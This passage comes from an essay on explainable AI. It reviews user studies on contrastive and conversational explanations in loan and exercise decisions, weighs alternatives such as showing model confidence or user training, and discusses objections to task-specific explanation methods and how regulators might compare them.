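An explanation can also be designed to improve the decisions people make after they stop using the AI. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built one for choosing exercises that suit a particular person. One model recommends an exercise, and another predicts what an average person would choose. The explanation covers only how the two choices differ, and a language model puts it into words.

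The researchers compared five conditions among 628 participants, including no AI and an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. Those who saw the contrasts became significantly better at deciding unaided than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. Contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative taught people less, but that difference was only marginally significant, so predicting people's mistakes may not be essential. The study measured only short-term learning. Measuring only accuracy with the AI's help would have missed the benefit, so a trial should measure unaided skill if that is what the employer cares about.

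Explaining through conversation has so far improved performance less. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with the AI's prediction. The control group saw only the prediction, while the other groups also had either a dashboard with five kinds of explanation or one of three chat assistants that offered the same explanations.

| Help besides the prediction | Accuracy | Average time | Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong |
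|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 22 min | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 34 min | 29% |
| Chat with preset questions | 67% | 52 min | 23% |
| Chat that also discussed the user's own reasons | 64% | 45 min | 26% |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 62 min | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the AI alone was right 70% of the time. All four explanation interfaces made people more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and the language model had the largest effect. The preset chats took longer partly because users had to look at two explanations before they could stop. Even so, a bank would be paying for much longer sessions without clear evidence of better decisions.

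The chats made the same explanations easier to request, but a loan officer mainly needs to know when the prediction is wrong. User ratings would not have exposed this problem. For example, in *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) had 20 people rate the output of a language-model router, and more than 90% responded positively about trust.

### Other remedies and their costs

Building a new method is rarely the easiest option. If someone picked the wrong explainer, they can switch to a better one, but other causes of failure need different remedies.

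| Option | Failure it can remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the question directly | No candidate provides the necessary fact about the model | Access to the model, and sometimes a great many runs |
| Use an interpretable model instead | The same | Rebuilding the system, perhaps with some loss of accuracy |
| Show confidence, or accuracy by type of case | No candidate shows when the model is wrong | Past cases with known outcomes |
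| Train the user | People can't use the information they have | Staff time, again for every new employee |
| Show no explanation | There is little room for improvement, or explanations do harm | Users have less basis for challenging a decision |

**Direct queries.** A lender could give the applicant a web form where she can change her figures and see the new decision. This would answer her question exactly, including the amounts. A responsiveness score is a summary of such queries. Cheon and colleagues sampled 500 feasible changes per feature when there were too many to list. If 1% of the changes worked, the chance that none of the 500 samples included one would be only 0.7%. The form's main drawback is that dishonest applicants could use it to find out which false figures to enter. The auditor's main difficulty is proving that a feature never matters, which can take an impractical number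 of model runs when features interact.

People can see all of an interpretable model and still misread it. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with a generalized additive model. Participants could see the curve for every feature, but they answered only about 48% of the questions about the model correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A chat assistant helped them no more than written answers to common questions.

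The participants beat the model, with an average error of 99 rentals against its 121. We can't attribute this to the explanations, because every group had them and everyone practised on 16 cases with feedback. Kruschel and colleagues had also deliberately weakened the model by training it on little data, which raised its error on the whole dataset from about 80 to about 130. A real company might well have done better to collect more data.

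The loan officer would benefit most from seeing the AI's confidence and track record. In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) asked 32 lay people what they would need for various purposes. Participants wanted to know how well an AI performed when deciding how far to trust it, but wanted features they could control when trying to improve their own outcome. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which explanations were not significantly better than showing the AI's confidence.

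A track record needs a fair amount of data. If the model was right in 80 of 100 past cases of one type, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 72% to 88%. A bank that wanted this precision for 20 types of applicant would need 2,000 repaid or defaulted loans, 100 for each type.

**Training.** *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial about an AI's limitations reduced people's overreliance on it. But training can't supply missing information. Kim and colleagues gave all their participants instructions and two practice questions with the answers explained, and the SHAP highlights still made them less accurate.

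**No explanation.** On the easy matching questions, people did slightly worse than the affinity scores alone, whichever highlights they saw. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest assessing each question's difficulty first and showing extra help only on hard ones. The gap in scores between the right article and the others could indicate difficulty, because it was much wider on easy questions. An editor could accept a candidate whose score was far ahead and spend the time saved on close cases.

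### Objections to building for one task

Designing for one task can be inexpensive. The Semantic highlights cost little to develop because they combine existing software for comparing sentences. For the experiment, Kim and colleagues paid each participant $3.15 plus a bonus of up to half that amount, or about $870 to $1,300 in total. Professionals cost far more, and Chen and Talwalkar recommend narrowing down the candidates with simulated users first.

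Whether a method built for one task is worth developing depends on how often people do the task. The highlights saved 8.8 seconds per hard question, so it would take about 41,000 hard questions to save as much time as 100 hours of development. A conference with a few hundred submissions would have to justify the work by better matches instead of time saved.

Another objection is that a method built for one task may not work for another, or even for the job it was meant for. A news summary repeats facts from its article, but a suitable reviewer may never have written a sentence that resembles the submission. Several reviewers may be equally suitable, and their publications are much longer than news articles. Kim and colleagues accept that academic papers would need a different display and regard the news task as a first test.

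SHAP's generality is less of an advantage than it seems. The software runs on almost any model, but a benefit on one task does not guarantee a benefit on another, so a careful team has to test it on each new task anyway. Some task-specific methods also transfer fairly well. Responsiveness scores work with any model that makes decisions about people, if someone writes new rules about which changes are feasible. The highlights that Guo and colleagues designed for house prices are harder to reuse because they require new unaided human judgements for every task.

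The most serious problem is that designers can tune a method to the test. Kim and colleagues wrote some of the distinguishing details into the summaries, and their method looks for passages that match the summary. They preregistered their analysis, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards but does not make the questions more realistic. Their SHAP highlights were unprocessed, and participants with SHAP were the most likely to complain of too many highlights. Marking only the three highest-scoring sentences would have made the comparison fairer, though the highlights would still have explained a useless score.

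Designing for a task is legitimate if the test resembles the real work. A team can avoid favoring its own design by having someone else write the final test cases, keeping them from the designers, and putting as much effort into presenting the standard explainer as the new one. Kim and colleagues' result is good evidence that task-specific highlights can work, but it doesn't show that these highlights would help editors.

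The last objection is that if every lender designs its own explanation, a regulator auditing lenders can't easily compare them, and each lender can choose the design that makes its model look best. Requiring SHAP from every lender would make the notices uniform, but Cheon and colleagues' results suggest that many would be useless to applicants.

A regulator could instead standardise the test by requiring every lender to report the share of refused applicants whose notice includes a change that would lead to approval, while leaving the choice of method open. Cheon and colleagues similarly want the rules to specify what an explanation must contain and how lenders construct it. They also point out that regulators can audit the model directly for discrimination, so the applicant's notice does not have to serve that purpose. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) likewise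 distinguishes auditors, who need structured evidence that matches the regulations, from the people affected, who need something they can understand and act on.

A common test would work only if the regulator also set the rules for which changes count as feasible. Cheon and colleagues give an upper limit of a billion on income as an example of a loose bound that covers everybody. With that limit, a lender could truthfully report that almost any feasible rise in income would get the applicant her loan.
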